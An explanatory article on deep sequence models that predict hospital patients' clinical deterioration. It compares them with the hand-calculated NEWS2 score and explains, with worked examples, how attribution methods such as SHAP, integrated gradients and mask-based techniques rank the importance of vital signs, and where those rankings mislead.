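# Explaining deep sequence models of clinical deterioration to clinicians

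## What do deterioration models predict, and what would it mean to explain one?

Clinical deterioration is the worsening of a hospital patient's condition towards cardiac arrest, death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Hospitals look for it in the vital signs that nurses record: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Since the 1990s, they have turned these readings into early warning scores, which staff can calculate by adding up points from a printed table. Deep sequence models are a newer tool. They are neural networks that take in the readings in time order and return one number for the patient's risk. Staff can't calculate that number at the bedside, so developers usually supply an explanation with it, most often a list of the vital signs that most influenced the number. Whether this list is as useful to a clinician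 as the printed table depends on what the model predicts and what the clinician wanted explained.

### Watching the ward

The events that deterioration models predict are rare. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system*, followed 55,083 adults on the general wards of four South Korean teaching hospitals for three months. They counted 0.90 cardiac arrests and 6.44 unplanned transfers to intensive care per 1,000 admissions. Each of the two early warning scores in the study had already flagged about a quarter of the patients who had one of these events fifteen hours before it happened.

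To use that time, hospitals run a rapid response system. Ward staff take observations at set intervals, a rule flags the readings that warrant help, and a team with critical care training comes to the bedside. Most of the team's work is routine. In the Korean hospitals, the teams gave fluids, drugs or oxygen, or recommended further tests, in 15.70 of every 1,000 admissions, more than twice the rate of transfers to intensive care. Occasionally they proposed a do-not-resuscitate order.

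The simplest rule triggers an alert on a single abnormal reading, such as a very fast pulse. It is easy to teach but produces many false alarms. An early warning score instead adds up smaller abnormalities, on the reasoning that acute illness seldom disturbs only one vital sign. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which defines the score used across English hospitals, cites an analysis comparing the two approaches. Calling for help at any single extreme reading would have added 40% to the workload and found only 3% more of the bad outcomes than waiting for a total score of 5.

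### One score, worked by hand

NEWS2 gives each vital sign 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from a normal range, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The table below shows the scoring for one adult patient, using the bands from the College's chart. "Scale 1" is the usual scale for oxygen saturation. A separate scale is used for patients whose lungs retain carbon dioxide and who do best at a lower saturation.

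| Measurement | Reading | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 22 a minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Air or oxygen | Room air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.3 °C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

A total score of 7 or more requires an emergency response. The nurse immediately informs the medical team, at specialist registrar level or above. A team that includes someone with advanced airway skills assesses the patient, monitoring becomes continuous, and the doctors consider a move to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. No reading in the table is extreme or earns 3 points, so the patient has reached the top tier through small disturbances alone.

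The example is also on the boundary between two response tiers. If the temperature had been 38.0 °C, a tenth of a degree lower, the total would have been 6, which calls for an urgent review and hourly observations. Anyone with the chart can see that this small difference changes the tier.

The bands have not changed since December 2017. The Royal College of Physicians' web page *The National Early Warning Score* still describes NEWS2 as the latest version. Researchers at the NIHR Newcastle Biomedical Research Centre are working on a refined score, but it is a proof of concept with no official standing.

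The score is widely used, but there is no strong proof that it benefits patients. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, pooled eleven studies and found lower odds of death in hospital where staff used the score (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.94), but rated the certainty of that finding as low. Seventeen of the twenty studies in their review compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, so the effects of any other improvements over the same period would be attributed to the score.

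The literature on deep models also refers to several other scores that can be computed by hand. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) is an older score built on the same principle as NEWS. Children need their own bands because their normal values differ, and the College advises against using NEWS2 under the age of 16. England's Paediatric Early Warning System (PEWS) therefore has four charts, which according to National Health Executive cover 0–11 months, 1–4 years, 5–12 years, and 13 and over. PEWS began on the wards, and *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children* (Kirby, 2026) reports that NHS England announced its extension to emergency departments in November 2026. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) combines vital signs with laboratory results to grade how badly a patient's organs are failing, chiefly in sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.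 Clinicians can also work out SOFA from a table once the blood results are back.

### What the points leave out

Suppose two patients both have a NEWS2 score of 7 at noon, but at breakfast one scored 2 and the other, who is now responding to antibiotics, scored 11. The College tells staff to follow the trend, and a nurse reading the chart will notice the difference, but the total doesn't record it. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) names this as a limitation of the score and reviews twelve attempts to modify it. Eleven of the modified versions predicted at least one outcome better than the original. One of the simplest used the patient's highest NEWS2 over the previous 24 hours and improved the prediction of death within a day among respiratory patients. The studies tested accuracy, mostly on old records, and none measured whether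 patients fared better.

The score also compares everyone with the same normal range. Some healthy people have a systolic pressure below 100, as the Royal College of Physicians acknowledges, and they get at least 2 points for it. The score can miss a large drop in pressure too, which probably matters more. A pressure of 115 gets no points, even in someone whose pressure is usually 160. *One Score Fits All*, a 2026 review of scores for older adults, reports that comparing systolic pressure with the patient's own earlier values improved NEWS2 only marginally.

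The score records oxygen therapy only as yes or no, so a patient whose need rises from two litres a minute to ten keeps the same 2 points. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Royal College of Physicians told staff to escalate any increase in oxygen whatever the score. The score omits age because its relation to acute illness is complicated, and blood tests because they take time and may be impossible in an ambulance. The College made these choices so that the table would work anywhere. A computer that already holds the patient's record could use the information the table leaves out.

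### What the models predict

To train a model, developers need a target that a program can find in old records. *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* (Lashen, St John and colleagues, 2023) used 951,591 sets of observations from a hospital in Abu Dhabi, labelling a set 1 if the patient entered intensive care or died within a chosen window, usually 24 hours, and 0 otherwise. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) studied patients already in intensive care, so it needed a different target: within the next 24 hours, death, the start of drugs to support blood pressure, or the start of mechanical ventilation. Training adjusts the model until its output, a number between 0 and 1, is high before such events and low at other times.

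Some deterioration models are trained largely to predict clinicians' decisions. In the Abu Dhabi test data, 4,556 observation sets had an event within 24 hours. Admission to intensive care followed 4,521 of them and death followed 71. The model was therefore learning almost entirely to predict transfers, which doctors decide on by considering free beds and the patient's wishes as well as physiology. Starting a ventilator is also a decision. A high score thus partly means that the patient resembles others on whom staff chose to act. An explanation of the score partly describes that resemblance and should not be read as a diagnosis.

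### How a deep sequence model reads a history

For each prediction, Sadanandan's model receives a processed version of the patient's chart, with up to 48 hourly rows of 26 numbers for vital signs and laboratory results. The program averages multiple readings from the same hour. When an hour has no reading, it carries the last value forward for up to four hours for vital signs and up to six or 24 hours for laboratory results, depending on the test.

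The rows then pass through a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM keeps a memory, which is simply a list of numbers, and updates it at every time step. Three sets of "gates", each a value between 0 and 1, control the update. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate sets how much new material enters, and the output gate sets how much of the result passes on to the rest of the network. For each number in the memory,

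new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new candidate value).

The network computes the gates from the current row and its previous output, so the patient's history changes how a new reading affects the score. A pulse of 112, for example, can have one effect after a night of readings near 80 and another after a night near 130. No part of the memory is reserved for the pulse or anything else during training, and a single number in it may blend several vital signs over many hours. Sadanandan's version runs one LSTM forwards through the window and another backwards, in two layers, then takes a weighted average over the hours. Those two layers alone have more than half a million learned weights. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common alternative, does much the same job with two gates.

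A temporal convolutional network slides short filters along the series instead of keeping a running memory. Each filter responds to a pattern over a few time steps, and stacking the filters in layers lets later layers cover longer stretches. A transformer directly compares every time point with the others and computes how much weight each should have in the result.

### Accuracy and alarms

Papers usually report how well a model separates patients as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events that set off an alarm, at every alarm threshold. The area is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with an event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one.

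AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of events the model catches, and precision is the share of alarms followed by an event. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the event's frequency, so whether 0.2 is a poor or respectable result depends on how common the event is.

Because deterioration is rare, a model can have a good AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 observation sets precede an event, and a model raises alarms for 80 of those 100 and for a tenth of the other 9,900. An ROC curve drawn in straight lines through that point has an area of 0.85, which is usually described as good in papers. Yet the model has raised 80 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 7% are true. If 2,000 of the 10,000 sets preceded an event, the same model and threshold would have the same AUROC but raise 1,600 true alarms and 800 false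 ones, so two thirds would be true.

Published results follow this pattern. In Sadanandan's data, an event followed 2.8% of the hourly samples. The full model, which also used radiology reports, reached an AUROC of 0.79 and an AUPRC of 0.19. This AUPRC is nearly seven times the chance level but still low. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024) studied emergency admissions in Salford, where about 5% of patients had a critical event. One of its models scored 0.90 on AUROC and 0.39 on average precision, a measure of the area under the precision-recall curve. A long history also does not guarantee a large gain. Without the radiology reports, Sadanandan's LSTM scored 0.760 on AUROC, against 0.749 for boosted decision trees and 0.717 for logistic regression.

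A ward needs to know how many alarms a model raises and how many deserve a visit. Cho and colleagues measured this while running a deep model, MEWS and NEWS at the same time. The deep model had the best AUROC, at 0.869 against 0.756 for MEWS and 0.767 for NEWS. At equal sensitivity, it raised about half as many alarms as MEWS and under a third as many as NEWS. The rapid response team intervened after only 21.59% of its alarms, compared with 15.84% for MEWS and 10.32% for NEWS. An alarm without an intervention is not always false, since a visit can usefully end in reassurance. The team could also see every score on a dashboard, which may have influenced when it acted, and Cho works for VUNO, the company behind the model. Still, it is believable that the deep model did better than the other two scores and that most of its alarms led to no intervention.

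The burden of NEWS2 depends on where it is measured. According to the Royal College of Physicians, about 5% of patients in a typical acute medical admissions area score 5 or more, as do about 20% of observation sets in a typical large hospital. Half of those observation sets would score 7 or more and call for an emergency response.

### Three requests behind "explain it"

A doctor called to the patient in the worked example may well want to know why the score is 7. The NEWS2 chart shows that pulse and respiratory rate supplied four of the seven points. The doctor can check the total by adding up the column again, and a companion chart sets out who should come and how soon. The charts meet these three separate requests together, but with a deep model, an explanation that meets one may not meet the others.

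One request is to show which inputs mattered to a prediction. Developers answer with attributions, which are numbers that give each input a share of a single prediction. The NEWS2 chart already shows these shares, because its score is the sum of the points given to each input. For a neural network, a separate procedure has to calculate the shares, and it relies on its own assumptions, such as which values count as unremarkable.

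An explanation could also let the clinician recompute the score. To do that, the clinician needs the inputs exactly as the model received them, including carried-forward values, and every step from those inputs to the output. A list of attributions does not provide this, even when the attributions add up to the score, because adding them does not reproduce the model's computation with its half-million weights.

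The last is help in deciding what to do. A list of inputs may help very little here. The Royal College of Physicians lists sepsis, fluid loss, heart failure, fever, pain, rhythm disturbance, an overactive thyroid and certain drugs as possible causes of a fast pulse, and the treatments for these differ and sometimes conflict. NEWS2 does not identify the cause either, but it comes with an agreed response to each total score and an instruction to consider sepsis at 5 or more in anyone who may have an infection. Conversely, a note on the screen that the last lactate result is twelve hours old could change what the doctor does next without explaining how the model reached its number.

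### Judging an explanation

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes. If a display attributes the alarm to respiratory rate, changing the respiratory rate in the input should change the output to a corresponding degree. An explanation is *plausible* if it agrees with what clinicians already believe. People easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one, because an explanation that makes medical sense feels true.

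A faithful explanation of the Korean model could differ from one that seems sensible to doctors. The model's inputs include the time at which staff recorded each vital sign. Suppose it had learned that a burst of readings at three in the morning predicts deterioration, because nurses check more often on patients who worry them. A faithful explanation would then rank timing first, and many doctors would take that for a fault. A display that named respiratory rate instead would look sensible but misdescribe the model.

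*Stability* means that an explanation stays the same when something that should not matter changes. The usual example is the random seed, the arbitrary starting point for training. Two copies of a model trained from different seeds may be equally accurate and still rank the vital signs differently for the same patient. Each ranking could be faithful to its own copy, in which case the models themselves differ and a better attribution method would not remove the disagreement. Stability alone does not make an explanation useful, since a display that named respiratory rate for every patient would be perfectly stable.

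An explanation could meet all of these criteria and still not help the patient. Finding out whether it helps requires comparing the decisions clinicians make with and without it.

It also matters whether an explanation concerns one patient or all of them. Lashen and colleagues produced both kinds for their best model, a set of boosted decision trees. They used SHAP, a family of methods that divides a prediction among its inputs. For individual explanations, they plotted each input's share for the observation sets with the highest and lowest predictions. They also averaged the size of each input's share across the whole test set, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the risk, to rank the inputs by importance. Temperature and respiratory rate appeared important in their results.

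This kind of ranking can mislead at the bedside, because inputs that have a small effect on every patient's score can rank above inputs that have a large effect on a few. In the same test data, only 2.5% of the observation sets with a recorded level of consciousness came from patients who were less than fully alert. If an input shifts the score by 0.30 in 2% of patients and has no effect in the rest, its average contribution is 0.006, and it ranks below an input that shifts every patient's score by 0.01. Yet if the lower-ranked input is level of consciousness, it may account for nearly the whole alarm when a patient has just become drowsy.

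## How is the importance of a vital sign calculated in a sequence model?

A ranking of vital signs begins with attributions for single predictions, as it did for Lashen and colleagues' decision trees. A deep sequence model requires many more attributions per prediction, one for each of the 1,248 numbers in Sadanandan's 48-hour charts. These form a grid of hours by variables, which developers then reduce to the short list that clinicians see.

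Attribution methods define an input's share differently, so two methods can give different results for the same patient and model even when both are calculated correctly. In the formulas below, x is the patient's grid of readings, f is the model and f(x) is the predicted risk.

### Replacing a reading

The most direct approach is to change one reading and run the model again. This is occlusion:

attribution = f(x) − f(x with that reading replaced)

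If the predicted risk drops from 0.62 to 0.47 when an ordinary value replaces the latest respiratory rate, that reading gets an importance score of 0.15. The score depends on the replacement value. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) compared a version of this method that draws a random number from a uniform distribution with their own "augmented" version, which draws from the variable's values in the data. Permutation uses another patient's reading as the replacement. An older form of permutation shuffles one variable across the whole dataset and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. This ranks the variables directly but doesn't explain the prediction for any one patient.

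Occlusion and permutation work on any model because they need only its outputs, but they require at least one extra run per input. That is manageable for 1,248 inputs. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) had 231 variables at five-minute intervals for a week, or 465,696 inputs per patient, and judged it infeasible to process them individually. Replacing whole stretches of readings at once takes fewer runs, but someone has to choose the length of the stretch.

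Both methods assume that changing one reading at a time reveals its importance. This fails when readings are redundant. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the respiratory rate is high or the oxygen saturation is low, and 0 otherwise. If a patient has both problems, replacing either reading alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both readings an importance of zero. Hourly charts contain many redundant readings. For example, a patient's pulse at eleven o'clock is usually close to their pulse at ten.

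### Following the slope

Neural networks also allow a quicker calculation. The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as input i changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for every input. Gradient times input is then simply

attributionᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a weighted sum, this product is exactly what the input adds to the total. In a curved function, it describes the function's behavior only near the patient's readings. Risk models usually end in an S-shaped curve that keeps the output p between 0 and 1, and the slope of that curve is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at a risk of 0.5 but about 0.01 at a risk of 0.99, so the attributions shrink about 25-fold in the patients the model rates as most ill. This last step shrinks all the attributions by the same factor, which preserves their order. But the gates inside an LSTM flatten out in the same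 way, and they can shrink some attributions more than others.

Integrated gradients deal with flat regions by averaging the slope along a path. The path starts at a reference input r, a set of values that stands for "nothing to report", and ends at the patient:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the readings move in a straight line from the reference to their actual values. A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at perhaps 50 points on the line, which requires about 50 backward passes regardless of the number of inputs. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness.

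The method assumes that the model behaves sensibly along the whole path. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) reports that developers working with time series typically use a reference of zero. In raw units, this would give the patient from the NEWS2 example a pulse of 56, a systolic pressure of about 52 and a temperature of 19 °C halfway along the path. No patient in the training data had readings like these, so training did not constrain the slopes there. Developers can make the path less extreme by rescaling each variable so that zero means average. But all the readings still shrink in step, and *TIMING* points out that the calculation then never tests what happens when the relation between past and present values is disrupted. Temporal integrated gradients, described in *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023), use a different path. The program cuts the series off at a chosen hour, holds the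 earlier readings fixed and varies only the last one.

### Sending the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the predicted score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until all of it has reached the inputs. The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each unit in the layer below contributed to it:

relevance passed from unit j down to unit i = Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

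Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, a is the activation of a lower unit and w is the weight of a connection. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two lower units, it passes 0.45 back to the first and 0.15 to the second. Apart from small losses, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the score. The procedure needs only one backward pass.

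The basic rule produces huge relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. Developers therefore use modified rules, often different ones for different layers, and the choice of rules affects the result. Deep Taylor decomposition derives such rules by approximating each unit by a straight line around a nearby point where the unit's relevance would be zero, then dividing the relevance according to each input's distance from that point. These points serve as a reference input, but the finished plot doesn't show them. The proportional rule also doesn't cover multiplication, which LSTMs use in their gates. A common convention passes all the relevance to the signal being multiplied and none to the gate, even when the gate determined the result.

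### Dividing the score among the inputs

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint profit among partners according to what each contributed. For a prediction, the partners are the inputs and the profit is the predicted risk. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in a set S have the patient's values and the rest count as absent. With K inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

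φᵢ = Σ { |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! } × { v(S with i added) − v(S) }

The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding i, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

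In the model that raises an alarm for fast breathing or low saturation, the input added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the other doesn't change it. Each input comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets an importance of 0.5, whereas occlusion gave both zero.

*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) lists four properties that only this division has. The shares add up to the total, inputs with identical effects get equal shares, an input that never changes the output gets a share of zero, and an input's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for each model. These properties, which people often cite as grounds for trusting Shapley values, apply only once v has been chosen, and none of them determines what value an absent input should have.

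An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible set, and there are 2 to the power K of them. For the seven inputs of NEWS2 that is 128. For Sadanandan's 26 variables, with the 48-hour history of each counted as a single input, it is about 67 million, and for the 1,248 separate readings it is a number with 376 digits. The SHAP methods are ways of estimating the values with less work. KernelSHAP runs the model on a random sample of sets and fits a linear regression, whose coefficients are the estimates. A set with k of the m inputs present gets the weight

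(m − 1) / { C(m, k) × k × (m − k) }

where C(m, k) is the number of sets of that size. With seven inputs, a set of one counts ten times as much as a set of three. A fresh random sample gives slightly different values. GradientSHAP is faster and averages gradients at random points between the patient and several reference inputs, on the assumptions that the inputs vary independently and that the model is roughly linear in between.

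KernelSHAP was designed for a single row of inputs, but a recurrent network's output also depends on its memory of earlier rows. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) therefore varies the whole sequence. It can switch off one variable at every time step, every variable at one time step, or one variable at one time step, by replacing the values with each variable's average in the training data. The paper also considers freezing the memory and varying only the latest row, as an earlier group had done with a model of death in intensive care, but this attributes all the importance to the latest readings.

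TimeSHAP reduces computation by grouping old time steps together. It moves a dividing line back through the sequence and, at each position, calculates the Shapley values of the parts before and after the line, which takes only four model runs. Once the older part's value falls below a threshold, TimeSHAP treats that part as a single input. Bento and colleagues built the method for bank fraud detection, and in the sequences their model flagged, TimeSHAP had to treat only the latest 10% of events as separate inputs. Older data in a patient's record may stay relevant for longer. For intensive care, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapted TimeSHAP to models that make a prediction at every time step, explaining each prediction from the steps up to that point.

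### How the reference input can reverse a ranking

A toy score has two inputs, a patient's current heart rate and their previous one, and equals the current rate minus the previous rate. If the heart rate has gone from 70 to 110, the score is 40.

Suppose the reference input is a steady heart rate of 80, which has a score of 0. Changing "now" from 80 to 110 adds 30, and changing "before" from 80 to 70 adds another 10. The order of the changes makes no difference, so the Shapley values are 30 for "now" and 10 for "before", and the current reading ranks first. If the reference is a steady 100 instead, changing "now" to 110 adds only 10 and changing "before" to 70 adds 30, so the earlier reading ranks first, although the model, the patient and the total are the same.

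| Reference heart rate (both times) | Share of "now" | Share of "before" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 80 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 0 | 110 | −70 | 40 |

For any steady reference r, the shares are 110 − r and r − 70, so the two positive shares switch order at r = 90. Integrated gradients give the same shares as Shapley values because the score is linear. A better approximation or a larger sample wouldn't change them either, since every row of the table is exact.

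Each row compares the patient with a different reference. Compared with someone whose heart rate is a steady 80, this patient differs mostly in the current reading. Compared with someone at a steady 100, the patient differs mostly in having started so low. A clinician could reasonably want either comparison but would need to know which one the display shows. When the reference is an average over the training data, as in TimeSHAP, it also depends on which patients were in those data. An average from intensive care can be well above one from a general ward.

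### Attention weights

Some networks compute numbers during a prediction that look like a ready-made explanation. An attention layer gives each time step t a raw score eₜ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weightₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ)

The next layer receives the average of the time steps, weighted in this way. Sadanandan's LSTM has such a layer at the end. The model has already calculated the weights, so displaying them needs no extra calculation. A display might show that the hour from 3 to 4 a.m. had a weight of 0.4.

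Treating attention weights as importance assumes that a large weight means a large effect on the output. But in an LSTM, each weight applies to a blend of readings from many hours, not just the hour displayed. The weights also have no sign, so an hour that lowered the predicted risk can have as large a weight as one that raised it. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) cites a further objection from 2019 work, that a trained model's attention weights can change a great deal without affecting its predictions. RETAIN, a network designed to be interpreted through its attention weights, has weights for variables as well as time steps. This makes the display more detailed but doesn't remove that objection.

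### Measuring what a new reading changed

The general methods treat 48 readings of one pulse as 48 unrelated inputs. Tonekaboni and colleagues instead started from the moment when new readings arrive and the prediction shifts. Their method, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), measures how much of the shift one reading can account for. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

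importance = KL(new prediction, old prediction) − KL(new prediction, prediction from the old data plus this reading alone)

The first term measures the whole shift in predicted risk, and the second measures the part that the reading leaves unexplained. If the predicted risk rises from 0.10 to 0.40 when a new set of observations arrives, the divergence is 0.311. A respiratory rate that alone would have raised the risk to 0.35 leaves only 0.005 unexplained, so it scores 0.306. A temperature that alone would have raised the risk to 0.12 scores 0.059.

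To find the prediction from one reading alone, the program needs plausible values for the other readings. A second network, the generator, learns from past patients how the variables usually develop together. The program draws many sets of values from the generator, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. This requires extra training and many runs per reading, and the scores depend on how good the generator is, but the replacement values fit the patient. FIT can also score several variables jointly, which Tonekaboni and colleagues consider important because heart rate and blood pressure can indicate instability when they move independently. The score doesn't show whether risk rose or fell, because both produce a positive divergence.

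FIT compares predictions only at the moment a reading arrives, so it misses delayed effects. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, addressed this with WinIT, which follows each reading through a window of later predictions. Removing only the ten o'clock pulse would reveal little, because the later pulses contain much of the same information. WinIT therefore takes the difference between two removals:

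importance of the reading at time a for the prediction at time b = (change when the variable is missing from a to b) − (change when it is missing from a + 1 to b)

If removing every pulse reading from ten o'clock to one o'clock changes the one o'clock risk by 0.20, and removing only those from eleven o'clock onwards changes it by 0.05, the ten o'clock reading gets an importance score of 0.15. WinIT then averages these scores over the predictions in the window. In Leung and colleagues' simulated data, where a spike affected the output only after a delay, WinIT located the spikes with an AUPRC of 0.996, against 0.002 for FIT. However, WinIT needs another generator, which has to fill in several hours at a time.

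### Learning a mask

Crabbé and van der Schaar's Dynamask looks for the smallest part of the chart that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It lays a mask over the grid, with a number m between 0 and 1 for each reading, and blurs the readings accordingly. In one version,

blurred reading = m × actual reading + (1 − m) × average of the neighbouring readings

When m is 0.25, a pulse of 112 among readings that average 96 becomes 100. The program starts with a provisional mask, runs the model on the blurred chart and compares the output with the original prediction. It then adjusts the mask to reduce a penalty. One part of the penalty grows as the output moves away from the original prediction, another pushes all but a chosen fraction of the mask towards zero, and an optional part discourages abrupt changes in the mask over time. Readings whose m ends up near 1 are the ones the program had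 to leave almost unchanged to keep the output close to the original prediction.

Fitting the mask takes a separate optimisation for every prediction. Jang and colleagues excluded methods that need such training from their comparison of running times because those methods are much slower. The chosen fraction also matters, and *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023), also by Enguehard, notes that in practice users tune it for each case they explain. A mask value is not a share of the risk, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that a measurement accounts for 90% of it.

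Masks that blur readings detect changes in a vital sign well but persistent abnormalities badly. If a patient's pulse has been exactly 130 all day, the average of the neighbouring readings is also 130, so the blurred reading equals the actual one for any value of m. The penalty then pushes m to zero, and a dangerously fast pulse appears unimportant because it hasn't changed. Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, learns the replacement values along with the mask, which at least removes the dependence on a fixed local average.

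Yadav and Subbian ran 14 attribution methods on a model of circulatory failure and preferred these two mask methods, whose maps changed smoothly and grew stronger as the failure approached. They examined only two patients. Dynamask's penalty can also favour smoothness, so a smooth map is weak evidence that the model's own behaviour is smooth.

### Explaining a change in risk

The strongest recent methods adapt gradients and Shapley values to monitoring. TIMING, by Jang and colleagues, modifies integrated gradients by keeping random stretches of the chart at their actual values while the rest moves along the path from zero. This gives the model more realistic inputs and breaks some of the links between past and present. The attributions keep their signs and take about 0.04 seconds per prediction, but they no longer add up to the difference in output from the reference. On a test that removes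 the highest-ranked readings one by one and sums the changes in output, TIMING scored 0.366 for deaths in intensive care, and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342. The improvement is small, given that each score has a standard error of 0.021.

Attribution methods can also explain the change in a patient's risk instead of its current level. A sepsis risk of 50% is an improvement if it was 90% earlier, but a deterioration if it was 10%. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies attribution methods to the current risk minus the risk at an earlier time. For methods with completeness and a fixed reference, this difference splits exactly into the contribution of the newest readings, the change in the contribution of readings present in both windows, and the contribution lost when the oldest readings dropped out. A patient's risk can therefore rise partly because a reassuring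 reading from two days ago is no longer in the model's input. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used Shapley values to explain changes in risk, producing signed attributions in real time.

*Delta-XAI* also introduces SWING, a form of integrated gradients that uses the patient's own chart one step earlier as the reference. The path runs through the real charts in between, so the model is never given implausible inputs, such as a body temperature at half its normal value. In the toy example, if the patient had previously been steady at 70, the reference would be 70 and the current reading would get all 40 points. Kim and colleagues compared SWING with 14 other methods on an LSTM that predicts deterioration in intensive care. SWING came first on seven of nine measures and took 0.35 seconds per prediction. The same research group designed the measures. Because SWING compares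 the patient's chart with the previous hour's, it can't explain why a patient has been at high risk all day.

Two methods from late 2026 come from survival analysis, where a model predicts the chance of surviving to each future date. *DynSurvX* computes one Shapley value for a variable's whole history, then divides that history into intervals and computes a value for each, which keeps the number of inputs small. *DynSHAP* compares estimators that ignore the dependence between time points with one that allows for it. In simulations, the time-aware estimator recovered time-dependent variables better for one of two leading models but not for the other, so the best attribution method may depend on the model.

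### From a grid to one ranking

An attribution map for one patient is already hard to read, and a monitoring model produces a new one with every prediction. In Yadav and Subbian's data, a week of predictions at five-minute intervals would yield nearly 940 million attributions for a single patient. They found no agreed way to combine the maps. With many of the methods, maps made five minutes apart differed markedly even though the patient was in circulatory failure both times.

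The usual recipe is the one Lashen and colleagues used, with a sum over time added once the signs are gone:

importance of variable j = average over patients of Σₜ |φₜⱼ|

The order of these steps also affects the result. In the last row of the toy table, heart rate has shares of 110 and −70. Adding them and then dropping the sign gives 40, but dropping the signs before adding gives 180, which could rank heart rate above every other variable in the model. Opposite signs are expected whenever a network has learned to respond to a trend, because a trend is a difference between readings.

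When importance is calculated by averaging absolute values, a clinician can't tell whether a variable raised or lowered the risk. If temperature adds 0.10 to the risk for half the patients and subtracts 0.10 for the other half, while blood pressure adds 0.06 for everyone, temperature ranks first even though its average effect is zero. *TimeSliver* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping separate positive and negative scores for each time point. A plot can also show the direction of each effect by using one dot per patient instead of a single bar.

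The total also hides when a variable mattered. A variable that mattered only in the last hour can have the same total as one with a small effect all day, although the first might call for a fresh look at the patient and the second might reflect a chronic condition. Some papers show how importance changes over time. *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients* charts Shapley values hour by hour over the 24 hours before death, averaged first within each admission and then across admissions.

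The loss of information about interactions is the hardest to notice. One model might add 0.20 to the risk only when the pulse is fast and the blood pressure is low, while another adds 0.10 for each separately. For a patient with both, each sign has a Shapley value of 0.10 in either model, so the rankings are identical. But if the pressure reading returned to normal, the risk would fall by 0.20 in the first model and by 0.10 in the second. The individual attributions already lack this information, so no way of averaging them can recover it.

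### Choices hidden in the plot

Model developers decide how to fill gaps in the chart before they calculate importance. In *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021) took the median of the vital signs for each hour and of the laboratory results for each eight-hour period. They carried the last value forward when one was missing and entered −1 for anything never measured. If half the patients in such a dataset have a lactate of 2 and the other half were never tested, the average lactate is 0.5, a value that no patient had. If that average is the reference, the attribution for lactate mixes the effect of the test result with the effect of a doctor's decision to order the test.

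Carried-forward values cause a different distortion. If a nurse counts the breathing rate at eight o'clock and the program copies it to nine, ten and eleven, one observation fills four cells. Occluding the original leaves the three copies in place, so the only real measurement may appear unimportant. Kim and colleagues also warn, using an invented example, that standard methods can credit the latest copies because models tend to give recent inputs more weight. A clinician shown "respiratory rate, 11:00" would then look for a reading that nobody took.

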